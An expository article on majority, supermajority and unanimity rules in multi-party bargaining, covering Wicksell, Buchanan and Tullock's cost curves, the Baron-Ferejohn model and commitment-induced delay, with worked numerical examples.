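# Majority and unanimity rules in bargaining among many parties

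## The choice of a decision rule and its two costs

A group that negotiates a joint deal needs a decision rule, which sets the number q of its n members who must accept a proposal before it binds all of them. Under the unanimity rule, q equals n and every party has a veto. Majority rule requires only that more than half of the parties accept. A supermajority rule requires more than a bare majority but fewer than all. Parties that share a budget, a river or a treaty face this choice, and economists have argued about it since the end of the nineteenth century.

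Suppose three towns, A, B and C, can save 12 million dollars by building one waterworks instead of three. The 12 million is the surplus, the parties' total gain from agreeing. If talks fail, each town builds its own works and saves nothing, so its fallback payoff, the amount it gets without an agreement, is zero. When all three must accept, no town can end up below zero, and a split of 4 million each looks natural. But C may refuse 4 million and insist on 6, knowing that A and B get nothing unless it accepts. A party that refuses a deal it would gain from, in order to get a larger share, is a holdout. When only two must accept, A and B can agree without C and take 6 million each. They are then a minimum winning coalition, one with exactly as many members as the rule requires.

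C has now been excluded. It receives no share of the surplus, but it is no worse off than if the talks had failed. If A and B could also vote to charge C 3 million for pipes that C will never use, they would have 15 million to share, and C would suffer expropriation, ending up 3 million below its fallback payoff. Many formal models and experiments allow only exclusion. In the bargaining game in Miller and Vanberg's *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, no player can receive a negative amount, so a majority can deprive a player of the share that a veto would have secured but cannot impose an outright loss. Results from such games understate what a minority risks wherever a majority can tax, fine or reassign property.

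### Wicksell's case for unanimity

The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell worried about expropriation. In an 1896 essay on just taxation, he called it a "blatant injustice" to make people pay for an activity that does not further their interests or even runs against them (quoted in DBx, *Quotation of the Day*, 2017). His remedy was to make public spending depend on the consent of those who pay for it. Under this proposal, a unanimous vote guarantees that everyone's benefit from a public good is in proportion to the tax they pay for it (*The Wicksellian Unanimity Rule*, 2009).

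*Was Knut Wicksell a conservative or a radical?* (Blankart, 1998) argues that Wicksell's proposal would have moved the tax burden from the poor to the rich in the Sweden of that time, although a unanimity rule can look like a way to keep taxes on the rich low. The proposal combined unanimity with a general franchise and proportional representation. Wicksell also thought that a spending programme that fails to win even a majority under the usual taxes might pass quickly if vetoes forced its backers to find a way of sharing the cost that nearly everyone could accept. Wicksell conceded that agreement need not be complete, and wrote of "relative unanimity". *In Search of Optimum "Relative Unanimity"* (Cebula and Kafoglis, 1982) frames the issue as whether full unanimity takes so much time that a group should settle for something less.

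### Buchanan and Tullock's two curves

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock turned that concession into a theory in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). Its core is the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, available online at Econlib. They imagine a person who must choose a decision rule before any particular issue has come up. This person expects to be sometimes in the winning coalition and sometimes in the losing one, but cannot predict which on a given day. Self-interest then leads them to the rule with the lowest expected total of external costs and decision costs. External costs are the losses that a collective decision imposes on parties who did not consent to it. Decision costs are the time, effort and surplus lost in reaching agreement.

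External costs are highest at q = 1, where any single member can commit the whole group. Buchanan and Tullock give the example of a town where any resident can order street repairs at all taxpayers' expense. Each resident weighs the full benefit of a smooth street against a small part of the bill, so the town spends far too much on roads. As q rises, fewer decisions go against any given person. The cost reaches zero only at q = n, since nobody consents to their own loss. Econlib's *The Rule of Unanimity*, the chapter that follows, makes the point with an oil field that many owners drill. An owner with unusually modern equipment gains when the group limits drilling, but a majority with older equipment will set quotas to suit its own. That owner is better off than without limits but still bears a cost that only a veto would remove.

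Decision costs rise with q, and most steeply near unanimity. At low q, a member who asks for too much is easy to replace, so holding out gains little. Close to unanimity, there is nobody to replace them with. Each member is then the only seller of a consent the group needs, and can try to capture the whole gain. In Econlib's *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock separate this effect from that of the number of consents required. Collecting 51 signatures from a group of 51 is much harder than collecting 51 from a group of 100, because the larger group has 49 other people who could take a stubborn member's place. They cite American towns where objections from 20 per cent of nearby owners stop a change to the zoning of a plot. Getting four-fifths of the neighbours to agree is far easier than getting all of them to agree.

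How steeply the curve rises near unanimity is an empirical question. Requiring more people to agree creates more chances of a refusal, but people might also be more willing to agree when their refusal would block the deal for everyone. Miller and Vanberg point out that Buchanan and Tullock expected the opposite, that a veto makes each person bargain harder. Miller and Vanberg's laboratory test supports this expectation.

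An invented example shows how the two cost curves produce a rule. Suppose a council of nine needs q votes to pass a proposal. Each member's expected external cost is 5 for every member whom a winning coalition can ignore, or 5 × (9 − q). The decision cost is 36 ÷ (10 − q), which rises slowly while a coalition can do without several members and steeply as q approaches nine.

| Acceptances needed (q) | External cost | Decision cost | Total |
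|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (bare majority) | 20 | 7.2 | 27.2 |
| 6 | 15 | 9 | 24 |
| 7 | 10 | 12 | 22 |
| 8 | 5 | 18 | 23 |
| 9 (unanimity) | 0 | 36 | 36 |

The best rule, the one with the lowest total cost, is seven out of nine. If each overridden member adds 10 to the external cost instead of 5, the best rule rises to q = 8. If each adds only 1, it falls to q = 4, less than half the council. Under a rule that low, two rival coalitions can both win on the same issue, but such rules do exist. Four of the nine justices of the US Supreme Court can grant a case a hearing. Rae (1969) observes in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice* that this does no harm, because hearing one case does not prevent the court from hearing another.

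Buchanan and Tullock concluded that a bare majority has no special standing. It would be the best rule in general only if one of the curves had a sharp kink at the midpoint, and they saw no reason to expect one. They also concluded that one group should use different rules for different kinds of decisions. Where a decision can take away property or basic rights, the external-cost curve stays high until the rule is close to unanimity, and a sensible person will accept a lot of bargaining in return for something close to a veto. A group should not decide a matter collectively if leaving it to private action would cost less than even the best rule. This would be true for the nine councillors if private action cost them 20 each, since the lowest total under any rule is 22, at q = 7.

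The argument depends heavily on the chooser not knowing their future position. Someone who already knows that they belong to a lasting majority has no reason to accept longer negotiations in exchange for protection they will never need, and Buchanan and Tullock admit that their analysis has little relevance to a society split into fixed blocs. Rae also questions whether hours of negotiation and losses from bad decisions belong on a single scale. The theory is more useful for identifying what raises or lowers q than for calculating its value.

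### Guttman's objection and the compensation reply

The external-cost curve touches zero at unanimity, but *Unanimity and majority rule* (Guttman, 1998) disputes that this makes unanimity ideal whenever bargaining is easy. Suppose a flood barrier would benefit each of seven councillors by 10 and harm each of the other two by 2. The net gain is 66, or about 7.3 per head, so anyone who does not yet know which group they will be in and cares only about the average outcome would want the barrier built. Under unanimity the two losers veto it.

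Buchanan (1998) responded in the same issue of the journal, in *Agreement and efficiency*. Miller and Vanberg reply that Guttman has picked the wrong proposal. If the project creates a surplus, some version of it must be better for everyone than nothing. If the seven each pay 1 into a fund and the two each receive 3.5 from it, the seven gain 9 each, the two gain 1.5 each, and nobody has a reason to object. Buchanan and Tullock had already made this argument in their 1962 book, using the example of a factory whose smoke soils the neighbourhood. They argue that a tax on the neighbours to pay for the factory's filter can win everyone's assent, and that if no such bargain exists even in principle, the smoke was not doing more harm than the filter would cost.

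For compensation to work, money or something like it must be able to pass from winners to losers, and the losers must be able to trust that it will arrive after they have voted. Somebody must also know how large the losses are, and the two councillors have every reason to exaggerate and say that the barrier would cost them 20. Above all, bargaining must cost almost nothing. Here the reply runs into the other curve, the cost of bargaining, because compensation removes the external cost by making it a subject of negotiation. The two need 4 between them to break even, while the seven would pay up to 70 before giving up the barrier. Any sum in between is open to dispute, and either of the two can block the project alone.

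A further difficulty is that the same assumptions make every other rule efficient too. Econlib's *Pareto Optimality, External Costs, and Income Redistribution*, a later chapter of the 1962 book, grants that with full side payments any decision rule ends at a point where nobody can gain further without someone else losing. Under majority rule, a minority facing a harmful project can pay the majority to drop it. *The Disunity of Unanimity* (2003) concludes that with side payments and no transaction costs the voting rule makes no difference to the outcome, but that once transaction costs are positive, unanimity can block a measure that every member favours in principle. Guttman's objection therefore holds where the parties cannot make transfers or where transaction costs are high, and fails only where the choice of rule hardly matters for efficiency.

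### Yes-or-no votes and the division of a surplus

A bare majority is special for one class of decisions, although Buchanan and Tullock saw nothing special in it. Rae considered a committee that votes yes or no on proposals as they arrive, and asked which rule would let a member get their way most often. A member loses when the committee rejects a proposal they wanted or adopts one they opposed. Rae assumed that these two outcomes are equally bad, that all issues matter equally, and that each member votes yes or no independently with equal probability.

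In a committee of five where a proposal needs q yes votes to pass, a member's vote decides the result only when exactly q − 1 of the other four vote yes. Otherwise the others determine the result, which matches the member's wish half the time. The other four can vote in 16 equally likely patterns. Under majority rule (q = 3), six of these contain exactly two yes votes, so the member gets their way with probability 6/16 + ½ × 10/16 = 11/16. Under unanimity, the member is decisive only when all four others vote yes, and the probability drops to 17/32, barely better than a coin toss. The middle value of q does best because there are more ways for the others to split evenly than unevenly in any given proportion. *Proof of a theorem on majority rule* (Taylor, 1969) proves that simple majority is the only rule that maximizes the member's probability of getting their way.

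Later authors relaxed Rae's assumptions. According to *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule* (Schmitz and Tröger, 2010), majority rule still gives the highest total welfare among rules of this kind when members differ in how likely they are to favour change, so long as gains and losses are the same size. Without that symmetry the result no longer holds, and any supermajority rule may be best. If an unwanted change hurts three times as much as a wanted one helps, a proposal raises total welfare only when more than three-quarters of the members support it. On the council of nine that again means seven votes, this time without considering decision costs.

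Dividing a surplus breaks Rae's assumptions more thoroughly. Someone writes the proposal to win q votes, whereas Rae's proposals come from outside, with everyone's opinions already formed. Money used to buy one party's vote is not available to the others, so votes are not independent, and the stakes differ with the share each party is offered. Majority rule also fails to produce a stable winner. If A and B plan to take 6 million each, C can offer A 7 million and keep 5 million, and B can then win C over by offering 6 million. Counting votes cannot show which of these divisions is better, because the total is 12 million in all of them.

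Risk and delay remain to be compared. Parisi and Klick (2001), in *The Disunity of Unanimity*, analyse three parties who divide a fixed sum and choose the rule before they know who will be left out. Suppose that unanimity gives each of the three towns 4 million, while majority rule gives 6 million each to two towns chosen at random and nothing to the third. The average is 4 million either way. Parties who dislike risk prefer the certain 4 million, which is Parisi and Klick's argument for unanimity. The more they dislike risk, the more delay they should accept to keep unanimity. If a town values money by its square root, 4 million is worth 2 to it, and a two-in-three chance of 6 million is worth about 1.63, the same as a certain 2.67 million. Such a town should choose unanimity unless haggling would destroy more than a third of the surplus. A town indifferent to risk should give up its veto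 to avoid any delay.

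## The standard bargaining model: unequal shares but no delay

The equal split of savings, whether among three towns under unanimity or between two winners under majority rule, is only an assumption. Working out what each party would get requires a procedure for making and refusing offers. Most later work starts from the one that Baron and Ferejohn (1989) devised in *Bargaining in Legislatures* to explain how legislators divide benefits among their districts.

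In the Baron-Ferejohn model, n parties divide a surplus of 1. Each round begins with a lottery that picks one party as the proposer, each with probability 1/n. The proposer names a share for each party. No share can be negative, and the shares cannot add up to more than 1. The parties then vote yes or no on the proposal as it stands. If at least q of them accept, the division is binding and the game ends. If fewer accept, a new round begins with a new lottery, and the surplus keeps only a fraction δ of its value. This fraction is called the discount factor. If δ = 0.9, the surplus loses a tenth of its remaining value after each failed proposal. The number of rounds has no limit, and parties that never agree get nothing. Baron and Ferejohn studied majority rule, and later authors let q take any value.

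### The price of a vote

The study notes *Baron Ferejohn (1989)* (2016) begin with a two-round version of the model. In the last round the proposer can keep everything, because the others get zero whether they accept or refuse. Each party has a 1/n chance of being that proposer, so it expects 1/n from the last round. In the first round, a party's continuation value, meaning what it expects to receive if the current proposal fails, is therefore δ/n. It will accept δ/n or more and refuse anything less.

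Without a last round, the parties cannot reason backward from the end, but the share needed to win a vote is the same. Suppose that all parties play the same strategy in a stationary equilibrium, meaning that their strategies do not depend on past rounds. Every party then expects the same payoff, v, at the start of every round, and the proposer must offer a party δv to win its vote. The proposer needs q − 1 votes besides its own, so it picks that many partners at random, offers each of them δv and keeps the rest. If the first proposal passes, the parties share the whole surplus, and since their prospects are equal, v must be 1/n. Each partner therefore gets δ/n, the proposer keeps 1 − (q − 1)δ/n, and the other n − q parties get nothing. According to the survey chapter *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* (2020), this is the only symmetric stationary equilibrium.

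With five parties and δ = 0.9, a vote costs 18 per cent of the surplus.

| Acceptances needed (q) | Proposer's share | Partners' shares | Parties with nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (majority) | 64% | two at 18% | 2 |
| 4 | 46% | three at 18% | 1 |
| 5 (unanimity) | 28% | four at 18% | 0 |

A veto changes how many votes the proposer needs, but not how much it must offer for each one. When the group moves from unanimity to majority rule, the proposer therefore gains the entire 36 per cent that two parties lose. If the three towns divided 12 million under majority rule with the same δ, the proposer would keep 8.4 million and its partner would get 3.6 million, rather than 6 million each. Laboratory groups divide the money more evenly than the model predicts.

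Before the lottery, each party's expected share is the same under both rules. Under majority rule, a party has a one-in-five chance of 64 per cent, a two-in-five chance of 18 per cent and a two-in-five chance of nothing, which averages 20 per cent. Under unanimity, it has a one-in-five chance of 28 per cent and otherwise gets 18 per cent, which also averages 20 per cent. The two averages are equal for any n, q and δ, because the parties always share the whole surplus and all have the same prospects. A party indifferent to risk therefore has no reason to prefer either rule.

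Parisi and Klick's argument that risk favours unanimity also applies here, more strongly than the table suggests. Suppose again that each party values money by its square root. At the shares in the table, majority rule would be worth as much to each party as a certain 10.9 per cent of the surplus, and unanimity as much as a certain 19.8 per cent. But the shares would change too, because a party that fears getting nothing in the next round will sell its vote for less. Under majority rule the price s of a vote now solves √s = √0.9 × (⅕√(1 − 2s) + ⅖√s), which gives 7.9 per cent, and the proposer's share rises to 84 per cent. Under unanimity the price hardly changes, since nobody risks ending up with nothing. Majority rule is then worth only about 8.8 per cent, while unanimity is still worth 19.8 per cent. These parties should keep their vetoes unless the vetoes cause delays that destroy more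 than half of the surplus.

### Why the first proposal passes

No such delays occur in this equilibrium, because a proposer always does better with an offer that passes. A proposer whose offer passes keeps 1 − (q − 1)δ/n, while one whose offer fails can expect only δ/n. The difference, 1 − qδ/n, is positive under every rule as long as δ is less than 1. In the example it is 46 per cent under majority rule and 10 per cent under unanimity. The 10 per cent is the amount a round of delay would destroy, and the proposer captures all of it by offering the other four just enough that they gain nothing by waiting.

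A party gains nothing by holding out against such a proposer. Suppose one of the five parties refuses 18 per cent under unanimity and demands 25. In the next round it would have a one-in-five chance of proposing, and otherwise it would be offered 18 per cent again, but of a smaller surplus. On average, refusing brings it 18 per cent of the current surplus, the same as accepting. Everybody knows this, so the proposer can ignore the demand.

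A veto does not make parties bargain harder in this model, though Buchanan and Tullock expected it to, because a proposer can win a party's vote with a share of δ/n under every rule. An argument that unanimity causes delay must therefore add something the model leaves out, such as parties that can commit themselves to a demand or bluff about what they would accept.

The result also depends on a plain yes-or-no vote. Baron and Ferejohn called this procedure the closed rule and compared it with an open rule, under which the lottery picks a second party after the proposal. That party can either send the proposal to a vote or offer a rival division. If it offers a rival, the group chooses between the two, and the winner goes into the next round. The second party will send the proposal to a vote if its share is large enough and will offer a rival if it gets nothing. With five parties and two partners,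 two of the four parties the lottery might pick get nothing, so the chance of delay is one half. A proposer can lower this risk by giving shares to more parties than the vote requires. Baron and Ferejohn concluded that the open rule causes some delay but leads to more equal shares. In *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining*, Britz and Gersbach (2026) found longer delays and less equal shares than Baron and Ferejohn had predicted. This delay comes from the right to amend and can arise under majority rule, so it gives no reason to prefer majority rule to unanimity.

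### Equilibria with memory

Under majority rule, any division can be an equilibrium outcome, not just shares of 64, 18 and 18 per cent, if strategies may depend on past rounds. According to the notes *Baron Ferejohn (1989)*, this holds when there are at least five parties and δ is above (n + 2) ÷ (2(n − 1)) and below 1. For five parties the lower threshold is 0.875, so the example with δ = 0.9 qualifies.

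Suppose that the five parties, A to E, all expect A to get everything. Each of them proposes this division when the lottery picks it, and each votes for it because a rejection would only bring the same proposal back. If B instead proposes 20 per cent for everyone, C, D and E vote no. They expect the next proposer to punish B by giving a third to each of them and nothing to A or B, and a third in the next round is worth 30 per cent now. Any proposer who doesn't carry out the punishment is punished next. B therefore gains nothing by proposing an equal split, so A can keep getting everything.

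Restricting attention to stationary equilibria rules out such schemes by assumption. The parties ignore who proposed what in earlier rounds, so they neither punish nor reward each other for it. One defence of the restriction is that punishment requires everyone to know the history, which newly elected legislators may not. Another, which Baron and Kalai made in 1993 and *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* summarizes, is that a stationary equilibrium is the simplest kind and therefore the most likely.

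These defences are weaker for parties that keep records, and the schemes need very little memory. In *A one-period memory folk theorem for multilateral bargaining games*, Herings, Meshalkin and Predtetchinski (2017) let strategies depend only on the current round and the one before. They proved that sufficiently patient parties can still settle on any possible agreement in the first round, or never agree at all. The absence of delay is therefore a property of stationary equilibria, not of the bargaining procedure itself. Agreement without delay is most plausible for parties that divide one sum and do not expect to meet again.

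Stationary equilibria give a much firmer prediction. Eraslan proved in 2002 that their expected payoffs are unique under any q, even if the parties differ in patience and in their chances of proposing. Evdokimov (2026), in *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Stationary Expected Payoffs in Coalitional Bargaining*, extends the question to deals whose value depends on who takes part. He shows that delay cannot occur if adding a party to a winning coalition always leaves it winning and never lowers the value of its deal. Expected payoffs are then unique if a second condition also holds. For any two winning coalitions, it must be possible to move any member who is only in the first to the second, alone or in exchange for a member of the second, so that both coalitions still win and their combined value does not fall.

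One of Evdokimov's examples shows how majority rule can cause delay. Three parties bargain with δ = 0.9. A deal between B and C is worth 1, but any deal that includes A is worth only 0.4. In one equilibrium, B and C each require 3/7, or about 0.43, to vote for a deal. A cannot offer that much, so it passes whenever the lottery picks it to propose. B and C then both stay in the bargaining for the next round, which keeps the share they require high. In another equilibrium, they each require about 0.35, and A always makes a deal with one of them. A third equilibrium lies between these two. The delay disappears once a deal with A is worth more than 3/7. It would also disappear under unanimity, where only one coalition can form, but the three parties would then always divide just 0.4.

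### Parties that are costly to satisfy

Parties with equal prospects under both rules can be indifferent between them, but differences in patience end that indifference. Suppose that each round of delay reduces the value of a share by 5 per cent for towns A and B and by 10 per cent for C. Under unanimity every proposer needs everyone's consent, and a town that loses less by waiting can demand a larger share. Expected payoffs are proportional to 1 ÷ (1 − δᵢ), where δᵢ is town i's discount factor, so A and B each expect 40 per cent of the surplus and C expects 20 per cent.

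Under majority rule a proposer needs only one partner, so it chooses the town that will accept the smallest share. If C would accept less than the others, A and B would always choose C, and C's expected payoff would rise until it no longer accepted less. In equilibrium all three towns have the same minimum acceptable share, about 31 per cent. A town's minimum is its expected payoff multiplied by its discount factor, so C, the least patient town, must have the highest expected payoff. C now expects 34.5 per cent, and A and B expect 32.7 per cent each.

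Kawamori (2005), in *Players' Patience and Equilibrium Payoffs in the Baron-Ferejohn Model*, proved that under any rule short of unanimity, each party's payoff is inversely proportional to its discount factor, provided that all parties are fairly patient and have similar chances of proposing. The number of votes required, q, then has no effect on payoffs. On a council of nine that meets these conditions, patience is a slight disadvantage whether a proposal needs five votes or eight, and becomes an advantage only when it needs all nine.

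Fallback payoffs have a similar effect, but the losses can be worse. Miller, Montero and Vanberg (2017), in *Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values*, change the model so that after a failed proposal, bargaining continues with probability δ and otherwise ends, with each party receiving its own fallback payoff. They illustrate this with American bankruptcy, where creditors vote on a plan to reorganize a firm. If they cannot agree, the court may liquidate the firm and pay them in order of legal priority, so creditors whose claims come first have less to lose if talks fail.

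In the three-party example, put in terms of the towns, the sum to be divided is 12 million and δ is ⅔. A and B have nothing to fall back on, while C has an outside offer worth 6 million that it loses if a deal binds it. Under unanimity, C's consent costs 7.33 million, and A's or B's costs 1.33 million. Before the lottery, C expects 8 million and the other two expect 2 million each. Each town's expected payoff is its fallback plus a third of the 6 million surplus.

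Miller and colleagues prove that this formula, fallback payoff plus an equal share of the surplus, holds for any number of parties under unanimity. The formula does not include the probability of a breakdown, so even a remote chance that the talks will collapse gives C the full benefit of its outside offer. The parties agree at once if the deal is worth at least as much as their fallback payoffs combined, and otherwise they never agree.

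Under majority rule the outside offer hurts C. C's vote costs 4 million, while A's or B's costs 3 million, so A and B always choose each other. When either of them proposes, the proposer keeps 9 million and C gets nothing. C keeps 9 million only when it proposes. Before the lottery A and B expect 4.5 million each and C expects 3 million, half of what it would have had without any talks. In two cases out of three C suffers expropriation, since it loses an offer worth 6 million and gets nothing. Differences in patience alone cannot cause expropriation, because nobody in that version of the model has anything to lose.

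The pattern holds for every rule short of unanimity. A higher fallback payoff never reduces what others must offer for a party's vote and never makes them more likely to include that party. When agreement is immediate, the party with the highest fallback payoff never has the highest expected payoff. Expected payoffs may fall steadily as fallback payoffs rise, or rise at first and then fall.

Without a veto, a majority may even accept a deal that leaves every party, including its own members, worse off than a breakdown would. Suppose that three parties can divide 100 but would each get 60 if the talks collapsed. With δ = ⅔, majority rule has a stationary equilibrium in which the proposer keeps 57.8, its partner accepts 42.2 and the third party gets nothing. The partner accepts because, if it refuses, there is only a one-in-three chance that the talks collapse and it gets 60. Otherwise there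 is another round, in which it might get nothing. Miller and colleagues note that actual bankruptcy law, which does not require unanimity, places extra conditions on a plan, and these may prevent such outcomes.

Some differences between parties do not make unanimity the more unequal rule. In a model Evdokimov published in 2023, each member adds a different amount to the value of a deal. If all members are equally patient and equally likely to propose, raising q never increases inequality in expected payoffs and may reduce it. Evdokimov also describes a 2026 model by Casas, Gonzalez-Eiras and Loeper in which some parties add value and others add none. When most of a deal's value does not depend on who joins, winning coalitions can include parties that add nothing and exclude parties that would have added value.

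The decision rule also affects whom a group chooses to bargain for it. In a 2010 model by Harstad, which Miller and colleagues summarize, voters in each district elect a representative to negotiate over a public project. When the required majority is large, voters tend to pick someone attached to the status quo, because that representative gets a better deal if included in a coalition. When the required majority is small, they tend to pick someone enthusiastic about the project, because a coalition is more likely to include that representative.

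## Why a veto can cause delay: commitment and bluffing

A district can commit itself to a demand by sending a stubborn representative to negotiate, because that person will refuse terms the voters would have accepted. The economist Thomas Schelling described this tactic in 1956, along with another in which a government announces its terms in public so that any later concession would anger people at home. The Baron-Ferejohn model excludes such tactics, so a proposer in it can ignore a party that demands more than the share usually needed to win its vote. If a party could commit to refusing anything less than its demand, a proposer who needed its vote would have to meet that demand. Under unanimity, every party is tempted to make such a commitment, and their demands may add up to more than there is to share.

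*Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2008) models two parties who can bind themselves at a small cost. If commitments never fail, three outcomes are possible. In two of them one party takes the whole surplus, and in the third conflict is highly likely. Bargaining between two parties always requires unanimity, so the model cannot compare decision rules. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2023) extends the idea to any number of parties and any number of required votes q.

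### Three parties with tied hands

Miettinen and Vanberg add one step to the start of each Baron-Ferejohn round. Before the lottery picks a proposer, each party names a share and tries to bind itself to vote against anything lower. Each attempt holds independently with probability ρ. If it fails, the party can accept any share. For example, a government might base its demand in climate talks on its emissions per head, then lose that justification when new figures come out. Everyone sees which commitments have held. The lottery then picks the proposer, whose own commitment lapses. If the proposal fails, the parties choose new commitments in the next round.

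Suppose that three parties need unanimity and that each makes the highest demand that could ever succeed. A proposer can meet such a demand from one responder but not from two. A round therefore ends in agreement unless both responders' commitments hold, so the chance of agreement is 1 − ρ². Let S be the total that the parties expect to share at the start of a round. Either they share the whole surplus now or they start again with a fraction δ of it, so S = (1 − ρ²) + ρ²δS. Each party expects a third of this total:

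v = (1 − ρ²) ÷ (3(1 − δρ²))

If only one responder is committed, that responder can demand up to 1 − 2δv, because the proposer and the other responder will each settle for their continuation value, δv.

With δ = 0.9 and ρ = 0.6, the chance of agreement in each round is 64 per cent. Each party expects 31.6 per cent of the surplus, has a continuation value of 28.4 per cent and demands 43.2 per cent. In 48 per cent of rounds, exactly one responder's commitment holds, and that responder gets its demand. In another 16 per cent, neither holds, and the proposer keeps 43.2 per cent. In the remaining 36 per cent, both hold and the proposal fails. The parties lose 5.3 per cent of the surplus on average, whereas the standard model has no loss.

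Both responders in a failed round are holdouts, and neither would have done better by asking for less. Suppose one of them had wanted a deal even if the other's commitment held. The proposer has to keep 28.4 per cent and give the other responder 43.2 per cent, so the first responder could get only the remaining 28.4 per cent. That is no more than it expects from another round, and it would lose its chance of 43.2 per cent. Asking for more than 43.2 per cent is no better, since no proposer would accept. The demands therefore form an equilibrium, and the argument works for every value of δ and ρ.

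A less aggressive equilibrium also exists at these values. Each party demands 35 per cent, so a proposer can meet both responders' demands and keep 30 per cent, its continuation value. Every first proposal passes and the parties lose nothing. A responder who demanded 40 per cent instead would gain 5 points if the other's commitment failed (probability 0.4), because the proposer would then have 5 points to spare. If the other's commitment held (probability 0.6), the proposal would fail and the responder would be left with its continuation value of 30 per cent, a loss of 5 points. It would lose on average, so it has no reason to demand more. The same comparison shows that an efficient equilibrium for three parties exists only if ρ is at least ½.

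This threshold depends on details of the procedure. *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg 2024; journal version 2025) lets commitments bind the proposer too. An efficient equilibrium for three parties then requires ρ ≥ √(2/5), or about 0.63, so at ρ = 0.6 they can no longer avoid delay. If they make the most aggressive demands, the chance of agreement in a round falls from 64 to 35 per cent, and they keep about 84 per cent of the surplus instead of 95. In the 2023 version, letting the parties commit one after another instead of all at once lowers the threshold only slightly, to about 0.47.

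### More parties, longer delay

The most aggressive equilibrium gets much worse as the group grows. Each of n parties now demands everything the others would not insist on keeping, so a proposer can meet only one such demand. Agreement requires at least n − 2 of the n − 1 responders' commitments to fail in the same round. The table uses the 2023 version, again with δ = 0.9 and ρ = 0.6. In a symmetric equilibrium, all parties make the same demand.

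| Parties | Chance of agreement per round, most aggressive equilibrium | Surplus kept, most aggressive equilibrium | Surplus kept, best symmetric equilibrium | Lowest ρ that allows an efficient equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64% | 95% | 100% | 0.50 |
| 5 | 18% | 69% | 92% | 0.79 |
| 7 | 4% | 30% | 69% | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.4% | 4% | 20% | 0.92 |

With ten parties, at least eight of nine commitments must fail together for a deal to pass. This happens about once in 263 rounds, or once in 263 years if the parties meet annually, like the climate conferences that Miettinen and Vanberg use as an example. Each party demands 97 per cent. When a deal passes, one party gets that share of whatever is left, and the other nine get about a third of one per cent each. Under majority rule with the same δ, the proposer would take 55 per cent. Giving everyone a veto can therefore make the division more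 unequal than under majority rule and leave much less to divide.

The parties may instead reach a symmetric equilibrium with more moderate demands, if one exists. With ten parties and ρ = 0.6, there is exactly one such equilibrium. In it, each party demands 43 per cent, agreement requires seven failures instead of eight, and the group keeps about 20 per cent of the surplus. Every equilibrium at these values involves some delay.

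The efficient equilibrium breaks down in large groups because somebody's commitment is almost certain to fail. Suppose that ten parties make demands that the proposer can meet in full, and that each commitment holds with probability ρ = 0.6. For a responder considering a higher demand, the chance that at least one of the eight other responders' commitments fails is 98 per cent, and each failure leaves the proposer with something to spare. Asking for more is worth the risk unless the chance of a failure is no more than one half, which gives the condition ρ ≥ (½)^(1/(n − 2)). In the 2024 version the condition is ρ ≥ ((n − 1)/(2n − 1))^(1/(n − 1)). Both thresholds are about 0.92 for ten parties. Unequal demands do not help, because the party that gains least from its commitment could raise its demand by the amount of that gain and face the same odds.

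Commitments of middling strength therefore do the most damage. With ten parties and ρ = 0.3, demands are aggressive but often fail, and the group keeps 71 per cent of the surplus. At ρ = 0.6 it keeps 20 per cent at best. Above 0.92 it can keep everything, because each party expects the others' demands to hold and has little to gain by raising its own. But the most aggressive equilibrium still exists at these values, and in it the parties keep almost nothing. Which equilibrium they reach depends on what they expect of one another.

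Frequent rounds have a similar effect. If commitments fail at a constant rate over time, each one is less likely to fail in a shorter round. As rounds become very short, ρ approaches 1 and an efficient equilibrium exists for any number of parties. The most aggressive equilibrium also still exists, but its payoff falls to zero because several commitments almost never fail at the same moment.

Between these extremes is an equilibrium in which agreement needs only one commitment to fail. If each commitment fails once a year on average and delay costs 10 per cent a year, ten parties keep about 99 per cent of the surplus in this equilibrium. So when rounds are very short, delay is a coordination failure that the group could in principle avoid, whereas ten parties with ρ = 0.6 cannot avoid it. Miettinen and Vanberg caution that this result assumes a party can renew a broken commitment before the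 next round, however soon that round comes. A government that needs a month to rally public opinion could not do so if rounds were an hour apart.

### Requiring all but one

Buchanan and Tullock expected decision costs to rise steeply as q approaches n. In Miettinen and Vanberg's model, they rise only at unanimity. Delay disappears under every other rule, even one that requires n − 1 acceptances.

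If ten parties need nine votes to reach agreement, a party that demands 97 per cent will never get it. The proposer could meet that demand only if the eight other responders had no commitments, and their votes plus its own are already enough. Smaller demands fail too, because the proposer can leave out one responder. Suppose that every responder's commitment to 10 per cent has held. The proposer needs only eight of the nine, so any responder can secure its place by asking for 9.9 per cent, which gives the others a reason to ask for even less. They undercut each other until the share needed to win a vote falls to the continuation value, which is 9 per cent when δ = 0.9.

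The result is the standard Baron-Ferejohn division, in which the proposer keeps 28 per cent of the surplus, eight partners get 9 per cent each and one party gets nothing. Before the lottery, each party has a one-in-ten chance of exclusion but still expects 10 per cent of the surplus. This is better than under unanimity with ρ = 0.6, where it would expect 2 per cent in the best symmetric equilibrium and 0.4 per cent in the worst.

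Miettinen and Vanberg acknowledge that the comparison leaves out external costs. In their model, as in many others, nine parties can exclude the tenth but cannot expropriate it. They suggest that all-but-one should still impose much lower external costs than the European Union's qualified majority rule, which requires 55 per cent of member states with 65 per cent of the population. Governments that oppose wider use of that rule might therefore accept all-but-one. This argument is reasonable for a government that expects to be in the minority no more often than the others, but weak for one that already knows it will be the party left out, like the party with the best outside offer in Miller and colleagues' model.

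### When one spare vote is not enough

Miettinen and Vanberg's proof of the all-but-one result allows the parties to make different demands, but it assumes that they are equally patient, equally likely to propose and equally good at binding themselves. These assumptions matter because undercutting works only if the proposer can replace anyone who asks for too much, and differences between the parties can leave the proposer without a replacement.

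Suppose one of the ten parties has a fallback payoff so high that it will never accept a feasible offer. A rule that requires nine votes then gives each of the other nine a veto in practice. Nine identical parties under unanimity keep about 8 per cent of the surplus in the most aggressive equilibrium, again with δ = 0.9 and ρ = 0.6. The group would have to lower q to eight for an agreement to pass when one of the nine refuses.

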